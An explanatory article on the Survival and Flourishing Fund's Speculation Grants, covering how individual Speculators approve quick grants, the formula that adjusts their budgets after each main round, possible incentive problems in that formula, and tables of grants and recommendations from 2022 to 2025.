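# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants

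## What are Speculation Grants, and how did the program begin?

Speculation Grants are quick grants, mostly to charities, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) arranges outside its regular funding rounds. One person, called a "Speculator", can approve a grant without a committee, using a budget assigned by SFF. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist and co-creator of Skype. The grant also guarantees the organisation a place in SFF's next main round. The Speculator's budget then grows or shrinks depending on how the organisation's application does in that round, through a bookkeeping entry that SFF calls an impact future.

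### SFF, its donor and its main round

SFF began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had funded. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded the charity, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. SFF says it is concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and a large share of its grantees work on AI risks.

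The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, organises their evaluation and advises donors, but other bodies pay the grants. In answers to applicants updated in March 2026, SFF stated that it is not a grantmaking entity. Most Speculation Grants go out through a donor-advised fund that SFF maintains at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives the money away permanently and can then advise on its use, but the charity keeps the legal power to decide. Grants to for-profit companies go through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), whose main client is Tallinn. SFC is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. "SFF made a grant" is therefore shorthand for a process in which a Speculator advises SFF, and SFF advises whoever holds the money.

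SFF calls Tallinn a Funder, meaning a donor whose money a round helps to allocate. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the totals grew from about $2 million in the last quarter of 2019 to nearly $10 million in each of the two rounds of 2021 and about $21 million in each of the two rounds of 2023. SFF expects $63.64 million to be distributed in the main round of 2026, and it lists Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, alongside Tallinn as a source of many of the grants. Tallinn was still the only donor to Speculation Grants in February 2025, when SFF last described their funding in detail.

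The main round uses a method SFF calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". A small group of evaluators called Recommenders (twelve in 2025) read the applications. For each applicant, a Recommender states how much good another dollar would do and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) calls these "marginal utility functions".

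Suppose, for example, that a Recommender rates each dollar of the first $100,000 to a laboratory at 1.0, each dollar of the next $100,000 to the laboratory at 0.4, and each dollar of the first $100,000 to a summer school at 0.7. If the Recommender has $200,000 to direct, each organization gets $100,000, because the school's first $100,000 is rated higher than the laboratory's second. The laboratory gets its second $100,000 only when there is more money.

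The Funder fills in similar functions for the Recommenders, to express how far to defer to each of them. The software then simulates many ways of delegating the money and calculates grants from the figures. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their functions during the round, and in 2025 the Funder could also make some final adjustments to the amounts. Grants are not decided by majority vote. In the 2025 round, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was recommended $754,000, all of it by the Recommenders of one of the three tracks.

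The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects a main grant round to take six to eight months, and applicants receive money only after that. In 2026, applications were due on 22 April, and SFF planned to announce the results in September and expected to make payments by the end of the year. An organisation that missed the deadline had to wait for the next round. That wait is longer than it used to be, because SFF ran two main rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and has run one a year since.

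Speculation Grants are meant for requests that cannot wait for the main round. A Speculator can in principle approve one within a week of the request, though SFF does not guarantee a timeline. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. The same full application is required for both the Speculation Grant and the main round.

### The launch in 2022

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Tallinn started the program in 2022 by choosing about 20 volunteers, whom they first called Speculation Grantors. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the group had about $4 million, or about $200,000 each. Critch designed the process and its software with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong.

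Critch and Habryka had both already worked on the main round. SFF credits Critch as a co-developer of the S-Process, and in Chen and Habryka's *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka recalled building it in close collaboration with SFF. Having developers in common probably made it easier to link Speculation Grants to the main round, so that the round's figures could feed directly into the Speculators' budgets. Critch had also once worked as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street Capital, and the program's terms "speculation", "futures" and "settlement" are also used in trading.

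Speculation Grants were at first an optional addition to an application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) set a deadline of 30 August for the second round of 2022. It allowed applicants who filed at least a week early to also request an expedited portion of up to $200,000 from each Speculator who approved. The rule that a Speculation Grant guarantees an application consideration in the main round came later.

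SFF kept some distance from the first grants, warning above its list of them that they "may or may not align with the long-term vision of SFF" because individuals rather than a committee had chosen them. The list reflects this, with a cave exploration society and several mathematics programs for schoolchildren alongside research groups and policy organisations.

### Scott Aaronson's $200,000

The mathematics programs came from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, posted on his blog on 20 January 2022, Aaronson (2022) wrote that Tallinn had invited him "along with a bunch of other nerds" to join a new program, and that he had $200,000 to direct. He modeled his approach on the personal grants program of another blogger, Scott Alexander, and asked readers to suggest small and little-known charities.

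Readers had one week to send Aaronson a pitch by blog comment or email, and a single paragraph was enough. He then either committed part of his budget or declined. A commitment held only if the charity applied formally to SFF, nothing disqualifying turned up, and no other Speculator funded it first. A charity he declined could still apply, and another Speculator or the main round might fund it.

The only firm rule, set by SFF, was that the recipient had to be a registered, tax-exempt charity in the United States or the United Kingdom. That excluded individuals and political advocacy groups. SFF has since loosened the rule and can now recommend grants to charities in most countries and to companies in a few.

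Aaronson was free to choose which causes to fund within the rule. His interests included advanced mathematics and science teaching before college, endangered species, neglected approaches to climate change, and cheap ways of preventing pandemics. He planned to avoid two fields he knew well. Quantum computing, his own subject, already had plenty of government and private money, and he expected to have no advantage in AI risk because other Speculators were already covering organisations concerned with it. This is a fair argument for giving budgets to many people, since each can consider areas the others do not cover.

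About 20 proposals arrived. Later that year, Aaronson reported in *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!* that he had given the whole sum to mathematics and science enrichment for school-age students. He knew something about the field and wanted to make a statement for a cause he considered underfunded and unjustly attacked. He named or described five recipients and mentioned "four others". SFF does not record which Speculator backed which grant, but eight entries on its list fit his account.

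| Entry on SFF's list | Amount | Match with Aaronson's account |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Foundation of America | $57,000 | Probably Canada/USA Mathcamp |
| AddisCoder | $30,000 | Named by Aaronson |
| Maine School of Science and Mathematics | $30,000 | The "magnet school in Maine" |
| Eugene Math Circle | $30,000 | The "math circle in Oregon" |
| Summer Science Program | $13,000 | Probably one of the four others |
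| MISE Foundation, Ghana | $10,000 | The enrichment program in Ghana |
| Number Champions | $10,000 | Probably one of the four others |
| The Art of Problem Solving Initiative | $10,000 | Probably one of the four others |

Mathcamp was matched by elimination, as no other entry could be Mathcamp. The eight grants total $190,000. Aaronson had $200,000 and counted nine recipients, so a ninth grant of $10,000 would explain both differences, but no other entry on the list looks like that grant.

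The path from a suggestion to a grant could be short. Alex Altair, a former student of the Maine school, praised it in a comment under Aaronson's post. He described a remote boarding school of about 130 students that had just excitedly announced beating a $12,000 fundraising goal. Aaronson thanked him for an "exceedingly tempting pitch", and the school's grant came to two and a half times that goal. A group abroad could meet the charity rule by having a charity receive the money on its behalf. For the Ghanaian program, SFF lists the Online Giving Foundation in that role.

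Aaronson had hoped that his post would attract money beyond his own $200,000. An anonymous family foundation read about the grants and asked his advice on granting another $250,000 in the same field. He issued a new call for proposals in September 2022. That money never passed through SFF, so no measure of the program's size includes it.

### Growth since the launch

The Speculators' budgets more than doubled within the first year. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and many organisations lost grants they had counted on from its founder's charitable ventures. Tallinn responded to what SFF called "the recent extraordinary need" by doubling the Speculators' budgets. Readers quoted and discussed the announcement under *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*, where one commenter understood that the main round would not grow and that the change would only bring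 forward more of the next round's money. That fits SFF's practice of subtracting a Speculation Grant from whatever the main round later recommends for the same organisation.

On 3 December 2022, Critch introduced the program on the EA Forum (2022), the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, after a series of emails from organisations seeking fast funding. There were still about 20 Speculators, but their combined budget had reached about $10 million. Doubling the original $4 million explains only $8 million of that. The rest may have come from budgets that had already grown when the first grants were valued in the year's main rounds, though SFF has not published a breakdown.

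The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, last updated on 28 February 2025, gives the latest count as about 40 Speculators with about $20 million.

| Date | Speculators | Combined budget | Average per Speculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2022 | about 20 | about $4 million | about $200,000 |
| December 2022 | about 20 | about $10 million | about $500,000 |
| February 2025 | about 40 | about $20 million | about $500,000 |

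The average budget rose by a factor of two and a half in 2022 and then stayed the same, so later growth in the total came from adding Speculators. SFF gives two figures for 2025, a "typical" budget of $400,000 and an average of around $500,000, and does not explain the difference. Both can be true if a few Speculators have much larger budgets than the rest, as one would expect when the system rewards only some of them. These budgets cap what Speculators may recommend, so they are a poor guide to annual spending. SFF's guide to the 2026 rounds describes the Speculators' work but doesn't give a new count of them.

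Tallinn or one of SFF's advisors chooses the Speculators, who may remain anonymous. Eighteen had agreed by February 2025 to let SFF publish their names, so the public does not know who more than half of them are. The named ones are:

- Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, David "davidad" Dalrymple, Bálint Gyevnar, Oliver Habryka and David Kristoffersson
- David Krueger, Seth Lazar, Zvi Mowshowitz, Steve Omohundro, Justin Shovelain and Nate Soares
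- Irene Solaiman, Jessica Taylor, Deger Turan, Nell Watson, Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Most of them are known for work on AI and its risks, including the philosopher Lazar, the computer scientist Yampolskiy and the writer Mowshowitz. Aaronson is not listed; he may have left, or he may not have asked to be included. Both designers of the program are Speculators. Of the twelve Recommenders who evaluated the main round in 2025, nine made their names public, and five of those nine (Gyevnar, Mowshowitz, Soares, Solaiman and Watson) are also listed as Speculators. When a Recommender's Speculation Grants are valued in the main round, SFF's rules exclude that person's own figures.

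## How does a request become a grant, a place in the main round and a new budget?

SFF accepts applications year-round through a single form that covers both a Speculation Grant and the next main round. In 2024, applicants still had to complete three forms in a set order, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024).

Charitable groups must already have charitable status or a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money on their behalf. Individual researchers also need a fiscal sponsor. Companies must be incorporated and have a bank account.

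Any Speculator can then contact the applicant and approve a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says Speculators weigh its mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasons for thinking a project is strong. SFF expects them to tell the other Speculators their decisions, but nobody else has to agree.

### How long an applicant waits

Some Speculators may decide within a week, but others may wait until two weeks after the main round's deadline so they can compare a request with all the others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month. Charities then usually get the money in about 20 business days, although checks by the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. Background checks on companies can also take one to three months.

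Unsuccessful applicants can wait much longer to hear, because SFF notifies them only after the last date for approving Speculation Grants in the current round. In 2026 that date was 6 May, so an organisation that applied in January and whose request no Speculator approved might have waited four months. It would have received no feedback, and there was still a small chance that a Speculator would approve the request later.

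SFF also tells applicants that their chances are generally best while a main round is open. This timing suits the Speculators, who get budget back only when their grants are valued in a round, but it is less helpful to an organisation that has an emergency at another time of year.

### A place in the main round

Approval also makes the application "guaranteed eligible" for the main round. This rule dates from 2024. In both 2023 rounds, a Speculation Grant was still an optional extra for early applicants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) and *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023). For 2024, SFF wrote that, "for the first time", applicants had to request a Speculation Grant, and that it would discard applications without a request. It also described receiving the grant as a prerequisite.

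Before the change, Speculators provided early money to organisations that the Recommenders would consider anyway. Now they also decide most of what the Recommenders must read, but SFF tells them to review applications as normal and fund organisations they consider valuable.

Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but they don't have to evaluate it in full. They can also "whitelist" an application without one, which adds it directly to the round. SFF says this is rare, and only applications that arrived on time for that round qualify.

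For 2026, SFF added three smaller "theme rounds", each with its own Recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million in funding. A Speculator had two weeks after each deadline to approve a grant that would count for the round.

| 2026 round | Applications due | Last day for a Speculator to approve | Results planned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main round | 22 April | 6 May | September |
| Climate change | 10 June | 24 June | November |
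| Animal welfare | 24 June | 8 July | November |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment | 8 July | 22 July | November |

A grant approved after the last day still stands, but it guarantees a place in the next round instead. SFF also waits until that round to adjust the Speculator's budget. Because there is one main round a year, approving a grant on 7 May instead of 6 May could delay the adjustment by about a year.

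Applicants to a theme round fill in an additional form, but the Speculator indicates which round should consider the application and can choose a theme round that the applicant did not ask for. SFF has no specialist Speculators for the themes, so a climate charity's place in a round may depend on someone known mainly for work on AI.

### What "over 95%" means

SFF tells applicants that "over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant". This percentage counts only applications that Recommenders evaluated, and it is high because a Speculation Grant is the usual way to get evaluated. It is therefore almost no help in estimating how many applicants get one.

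Suppose 400 organisations apply. Speculators fund 97 of them, and Recommenders whitelist another three. Of the 100 applications evaluated, 97% have a Speculation Grant, but only 24% of all applicants receive one.

The grant directory Granted AI misreads the figure, telling its users that over 95% of applications receive a Speculation Grant. Clark (2026), an applicant, made the same mistake in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* and concluded that the real selection is in who knows to apply. SFF declines to advise applicants on their chances, so there is no obvious figure to use instead.

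### What the main round adds

The deduction for a Speculation Grant follows a short formula. If an organisation has already received Y and the main round recommends a total of Z, SFF recommends a further payment of

max(0, Z − Y)

The organisation receives the recommended amount minus its Speculation Grant, or nothing more if the grant was at least as large as the recommendation. For example, an organisation that has received a $50,000 Speculation Grant gets a further $150,000 if the recommendation is $200,000. If the recommendation is $30,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000, and SFF does not deduct the $20,000 excess from later rounds.

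The organisation ends up with the larger of Y and Z, so for a given recommendation, accepting a Speculation Grant can never leave it with less money. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that a poor valuation in the main round can hurt the reputations of both the organisation and the Speculator.

### How the Speculator's budget changes

SFF explains the budget arithmetic with a hypothetical example in which Alice, a Speculator, has a budget of $200,000. She recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, and SFF makes the grant. Her budget immediately falls to $150,000, and SFF records an impact future. Alice never receives any money. Her budget is a spreadsheet entry that represents how far SFF plans to follow her suggestions.

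After the next main round, SFF runs the S-Process software again in an "evaluation mode" to decide how much to add back:

1. The software calculates the grant's first-dollar value by adding up the value of the first $50,000 of Tallinn's money recommended for the Beta Institute. The most valuable dollar he grants in the round counts as $1, and no dollar can count for more.
2. Tallinn chooses a settlement budget, which is the total to return to all the Speculators whose grants are being valued. He can also leave this choice to the S-Process.
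3. SFF divides the settlement budget by the total first-dollar value of all those grants. The result is called the normalizer.
4. SFF multiplies the first-dollar value of Alice's grant by the normalizer and adds the result to her budget.

In one line:

new budget = old budget − grant + (first-dollar value × normalizer)

In SFF's example, Alice's $50,000 grant has a first-dollar value of $33,000 and the normalizer is 3. She gets back $99,000, so her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

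With a normalizer of 3, a Speculator breaks even when the average dollar granted has a first-dollar value of 33 cents. Alice's grants averaged 66 cents per dollar, so she got back almost twice what she spent. A grant can therefore be much less valuable than the best in the round and still increase the Speculator's budget.

The formula also favours small grants, because Recommenders usually value an organisation's first dollars most. In the earlier example, a $100,000 grant to the laboratory is worth $1.00 per dollar, but a $200,000 grant is worth only 70 cents per dollar, because the second $100,000 is rated at 0.4. A Speculator who wanted a larger budget would do better to spread money across several organisations.

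If the round recommends less than the Speculation Grant, SFF does not specify whether the excess dollars have any value.

### Competition between Speculators

One Speculator's result depends on the others, but SFF's example has only one Speculator. Suppose we add a second, Bob, who also has $200,000 and makes a $50,000 grant, and that no one else makes a grant before the round. The table shows three possible outcomes. In each, Alice's and Bob's grants total $100,000, and the first-dollar value of Alice's grant is $33,000.

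| Value of Bob's grant | Settlement budget | Normalizer | Alice's new budget | Bob's new budget | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | $132,000 | 3 | $249,000 | $183,000 | $432,000 |
| $33,000 | $132,000 | 2 | $216,000 | $216,000 | $432,000 |
| $11,000 | $80,000 | about 1.8 | $210,000 | $170,000 | $380,000 |

Bob makes a better choice in the second row than in the first. Alice's grant is as good as before, but she gets $33,000 less because she and Bob are dividing the same total. In the third row, their combined budget shrinks because Tallinn returns less than they granted. The program grows only when the settlement budget exceeds the sum of the grants, however good those grants were.

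How strongly Speculators compete depends on how Tallinn sets the total settlement budget. In SFF's example, he sets it at three times the total first-dollar value. If he always used that multiple, Bob's better choice would increase the budget to $198,000 and Alice would lose nothing. SFF does not explain how he sets the budget in practice.

Speculators who are also Recommenders are recused from valuing their own grants, so they can't inflate those values directly. But if Alice were a Recommender, she could still use the group's discussions to persuade the others to value her grant highly. SFF also describes removing her figures only for her own grant, so they would still count toward the value of Bob's. If the settlement budget is fixed, a lower value for his grant would give her a larger share.

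Speculators don't have to try to increase their budgets. SFF says Alice may spend some or all of hers on projects the main round is unlikely to value. She would then have a smaller budget for future recommendations, unless Tallinn or SFF topped it up.

### Could the formula encourage harmful gambles?

On 4 December 2022, a commenter on *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, Critch's EA Forum announcement, raised a more serious problem. They imagined a project with a 10% chance of looking far better in the next main round than all the other Speculation Grants combined, but which could do so much accidental harm that its expected effect is negative. If a first-dollar value can't fall below zero, a Speculator who wants a larger budget may still have reason to fund the project.

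The commenter was probably Ofer, a forum user who goes by that one name. The commenter mentions having co-written *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), a post by Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Ofer's forum profile also describes an interest in reducing the risks of activities in the effective altruism movement, including through changes to funding.

An impact market lets investors buy certificates in a charitable project, and later funders buy the certificates of projects that turned out well. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the certificates of a disastrous project are worth nothing, the same as those of a project that achieved nothing. Investors can therefore profit on average from projects that everyone expects to do more harm than good.

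The same can happen with SFF's formula. Suppose Alice grants $50,000, other Speculators grant $950,000 between them, and the settlement budget is $1 million. If she chooses an ordinary project, worth as much per dollar as the others, she gets back $50,000. Now suppose she chooses a gamble with a 10% chance that the Recommenders will value each of its dollars at 100 times anyone else's, which would give her about 84% of the settlement budget, or $840,000. Otherwise they value it at zero and she gets nothing, however much harm the project does. On average she gets back $84,000, more than she would from the ordinary project.

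The commenter added that the temptation is strongest when no other Speculator would fund the project, since Alice then wouldn't have to share any winnings. This worsens the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of many people can act alone, so the most optimistic person decides and is often wrong.

SFF has not replied under the announcement, and the only other comment asks when the next main round will be. SFF's 2025 description of the formula caps the value of a dollar at $1 but mentions no lower limit, so it is unclear whether a harmful grant could have a negative value.

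The comparison with an impact market is imperfect because SFF's Recommenders value a project by judging its application, often before anyone knows how the project turned out. If they can already see that it is dangerous, they can give it a low value. A Speculator would gain from funding a project they expect to be harmful only if Recommenders might be enthusiastic about it. That could happen, particularly because the S-Process lets a few enthusiastic Recommenders secure a grant without majority support.

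Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also worried that a careless buyer could enter an open market and push up the price of a dangerous project. SFF has one donor for these grants and invites its Recommenders, so this worry mostly doesn't apply. The Impact Markets team, who were building such a market, replied to the post, saying that prize contests carry a similar risk and don't routinely cause catastrophes. They also promised to remove dangerous projects from their market.

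Readers of the post suggested making people put up collateral, which they would lose if their project proved harmful. SFF could do something similar quite easily, because it already controls the rest of a Speculator's budget. It could give a harmful grant a negative value and take the difference out of Alice's remaining $150,000. The reader who proposed collateral acknowledged that heavy penalties can also discourage good but risky projects.

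For now, the restraints on Speculators are mostly outside the formula. Speculators have no money to gain for themselves, and those who care about SFF's mission have little reason to do harm to get a larger budget. Speculators who are sure they would use the larger budget well are more tempted.

Telling the other Speculators about a grant gives them a chance to object, but SFF does not describe any power to veto it. A harmful grant can damage a Speculator's reputation more than a useless one, whereas a formula with a floor of zero can't penalize it more. This reputational penalty works mainly among insiders, because Speculators may stay anonymous and SFF doesn't publish who backed which grant.

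The strongest safeguard is that Speculators only recommend grants. SFF can decline a recommendation, and the charity that holds the donor-advised fund can refuse to pay. To stop a grant, someone would still have to notice the danger in time, and the program is designed to let one person decide quickly.

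## Who has received the money, and how did the main rounds value those grants?

SFF's public record of Speculation Grants consists of an early list from 2022 and the results tables it publishes after each main round. These show between $20 million and $21 million in grants for 2022 to 2025, with most of the money going to organisations that work on risks from AI.

### The first grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's early list has 24 entries, totalling $1,705,000 to 20 organisations. The largest entry is $250,000 for Silent Cry, Inc., but the Language Model Safety Fund received more in total, with grants of $150,000 and $190,000. The Effective Institutions Project received $190,000 in three grants, Second Foundation $180,000 and PARPA $110,000. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic-preparedness group that represents volunteers for vaccine trials, received $75,000, and the Cave Exploration Society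 $20,000. The list also includes the eight education grants that match Aaronson's account.

Nine of the 20 organisations also appear in the results that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) published for the first main round of that year.

| Organisation | Speculation Grants | Main round's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Language Model Safety Fund | $340,000 | $582,000 |
| Convergent Research | $100,000 | $389,000 |
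| Foresight Institute | $80,000 | $15,000 |
| 1Day Sooner | $75,000 | $500,000 |
| Topos Institute | $50,000 | $397,000 |
| AddisCoder | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Maine School of Science and Mathematics | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Cave Exploration Society | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| MISE Foundation, Ghana | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The round recommended larger grants than the Speculators had made to four of the nine organizations. One of the four, the Topos Institute, which does research in applied mathematics, was recommended almost eight times as much. The round recommended $35,000 in total for the other five, which had received $170,000 in Speculation Grants. It recommended $5,000 each for the caving society and three of the education charities, and the identical amounts look more like tokens than careful estimates of what each could use.

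Of the other 11 organisations, three (PARPA, Roman Yampolskiy's laboratory at the University of Louisville and the Effective Institutions Project) received recommendations in later rounds. The remaining eight, including Silent Cry and Second Foundation, do not appear in any of the main-round tables from 2022 to 2025. Together they had received $570,000, a third of the money on the early list. SFF's tables don't show whether these organisations never entered a main round or the Recommenders gave them nothing.

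### Totals by round

After the early list, the round tables are the main source. They show one Speculation Grant amount per application, even when it combines several grants. For example, the Language Model Safety Fund's two grants appear as a single $340,000. The table below therefore counts funded applications and gives medians per application. The "excess" is the part of the Speculation Grants that exceeded the main round's recommendation. The last column gives the total for the whole round, taken mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* for past rounds.

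| Round | Applications with a Speculation Grant | Total | Median | Number above recommendation | Excess | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | 9 | $735,000 | $50,000 | 5 | $135,000 | $8.06 million |
| 2022, second half | 6 | $667,325 | $50,000 | 1 | $3,645 | $10 million |
| 2023, first half | 11 | $2,170,000 | $155,000 | 1 | $199,000 | $21 million |
| 2023, second half | 12 | $3,702,645 | $262,500 | 7 | $1,733,827 | $21.29 million |
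| 2024 | 71 | $4,833,976 | $20,000 | 7 | $847,256 | $19.86 million |
| 2025 | 82 | $7,672,101 | $40,000 | 7 | $589,911 | $34.92 million |
| 2026, main round | | | | | | $63.64 million |

Speculation Grants grew faster than the rounds did. They equalled less than 10% of the total in each 2022 round and 22% in 2025. For 2026, the table lists only the round's total, which is already far above the $20 million to $40 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated for the main and theme rounds together.

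In the early rounds, a few grants made up most of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists six Speculation Grants, and the $400,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure was 60% of their total. The Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists 11. The largest were $401,000 for the Church Lab Meiosis Team, a biology group, and $380,000 for FAR Labs, a Berkeley co-working space run by the AI safety research organisation FAR AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI was the only grantee in that round to receive more from Speculators ($315,000) than the round recommended ($116,000).

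Five organisations account for 29% of all the Speculation Grants in the round tables:

| Organisation | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $0 | $600,000 | $1,120,000 | $285,000 | $2,005,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $400,000 | $250,000 | $420,000 | $150,000 | $1,220,000 |
| MATS (SERI MATS in 2023) | $0 | $885,000 | $55,000 | $95,000 | $1,035,000 |
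| FAR AI | $0 | $550,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $770,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $0 | $577,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $727,000 |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund received $1.12 million in 2024, the largest amount on record. A typical Speculator's budget is about $400,000, so several Speculators probably contributed. The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, so the program's original charities-only rule would probably have excluded it.

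Habryka, who runs Lightcone, and Yampolskiy, whose laboratory received $100,000 on the early list and $115,000 in the first round of 2023, are both Speculators. Any other Speculator could have approved the grants to their organisations, and outsiders cannot check who did. In all four rounds where Lightcone had a Speculation Grant, the main round recommended more for it than the Speculators had given.

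### The large excesses of late 2023

For its second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported $2.51 million in funding beyond what the round had recommended. Seven Speculation Grants accounted for $1.73 million of this. The other $777,000 came from a $1 million gift that Tallinn had made on his own initiative to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The round recommended only $223,000 for the group.

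| Organisation | Speculation Grant | Recommended from Tallinn through SFF or SFC | Recommended by Lightspeed Grants | Recommended from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERI MATS | $885,000 | $48,000 | $297,818 | $0 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 | $397,875 | $22,125 | $0 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $577,000 | $60,000 | $226,500 | $769,000 |
| Orthogonal | $275,000 | $0 | $493,000 | $0 |
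| Wytham Abbey | $275,000 | $0 | $76,000 | $0 |
| Topos Institute | $70,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $13,645 | $1,000 | $0 | $252,000 |

Several of these grants look like serious misjudgements in the third column because it leaves out the other money that most of the organisations had on the way. Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that Tallinn largely financed, settled its amounts first. SFF then entered them into its own round so that the two programs would not overfund the same applicants. A Recommender who thought Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, could use about $500,000 would have seen that Lightspeed had already covered that amount, and so would have added nothing.

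SFF's round had two Funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI and other extreme risks. The round recommended $829,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, which was well above the centre's Speculation Grant. The Future of Life Institute accounted for $769,000 of this and Tallinn for only $60,000. SFF subtracts a Speculation Grant only from Tallinn's part. The Oxford China Policy Lab is a similar case.

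This explanation works less well for SERI MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Speculators had given it more than two and a half times the $345,818 that Lightspeed and SFF together recommended. SFF counts the Lightspeed money when it calculates the excess, which reduces the figure for SERI MATS from $837,000 to $539,182. But the following year's Recommenders can't have thought badly of the program, because they recommended $639,000 for it under its new name.

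The Topos Institute received no money from either of the other sources. Its low recommendation may reflect who was judging that year more than the institute itself. From the first half of 2022 to 2025, the six main rounds recommended $397,000, $653,000, $69,000, $4,000, $213,000 and $220,000 for it. SFF warns applicants that the Recommenders change each round and may have different opinions. A Speculator's grant to the same institute could look excellent or poor depending on which round valued it.

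### Were the small grants mainly tickets to the main round?

The number of applications with a Speculation Grant rose from 12 to 71 in 2024, the first year SFF required one for guaranteed consideration. The median amount fell from $262,500 to $20,000. Of the 71 amounts in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), 21 were $10,000 and 19 were $20,000.

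| Size of Speculation Grant | Number in 2024 | Total in 2024 | Number in 2025 | Total in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 or less | 42 | $625,000 | 20 | $324,000 |
| Over $20,000, up to $50,000 | 14 | $539,000 | 25 | $880,000 |
| Over $50,000, up to $100,000 | 5 | $360,000 | 15 | $1,205,000 |
| Over $100,000 | 10 | $3,310,000 | 22 | $5,263,000 |

Some of these small grants probably did not meet an urgent need. In 2024 Speculators gave $10,000 to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the main round recommended $522,000 for it. The Tarbell Fellowship, for journalists who cover AI, received $10,000 from Speculators and a recommendation of $520,000. The round recommended about $7.4 million in total for the 42 organisations that had received $20,000 or less from Speculators, almost 12 times the total of those grants.

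Speculators also have a practical reason to keep such grants small. A speculator with a budget of $400,000 can admit 40 organisations to a main round at $10,000 each, but only two at $200,000 each.

The new rule is the simplest explanation for such a sudden change, and most of the small grants in 2024 were probably meant mainly to secure a place. Some applicants may instead have asked for little, or needed only enough to pay one person until the main round's money arrived. The budget formula also favours small grants, but it already did so before 2024.

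The pattern was weaker in 2025. Only seven grants were exactly $10,000, the most common amount was $30,000, and the median grant doubled. In both years, grants of more than $100,000 made up over two-thirds of the money. For most organisations, the program had become mainly a way into the main round, but most of its money still went out as substantial early funding.

### The 2025 grants

The 82 amounts in the 2025 table range from $10,000 to $520,000. The first six rows below show the largest amounts, and the other five show small grants that came before large recommendations.

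| Organisation | Speculation Grant | Total recommendation | Part offered as a matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $0 |
| RAND Technology and Security Policy Center | $490,000 | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $0 |
| The Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $0 |
| Ovelle Bio | $305,000 | $667,000 | $0 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $285,000 | $772,000 | $0 |
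| PIBBSS | $20,000 | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $20,000 | $783,000 | $200,000 |
| SecureBio | $20,000 | $754,000 | $0 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $20,000 | $593,000 | $0 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $20,000 | $572,000 | $300,000 |

Matching pledges, introduced in 2025, make that year's recommendations harder to compare with earlier ones. Tallinn pays a pledge only as the organisation raises money from others. PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, had to raise $994,000 by the end of June 2026 to collect its full pledge. For PIBBSS and 11 other organisations, the pledge covered everything the round added to their Speculation Grants. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it needed to raise about $2.8 million to claim its $696,000.

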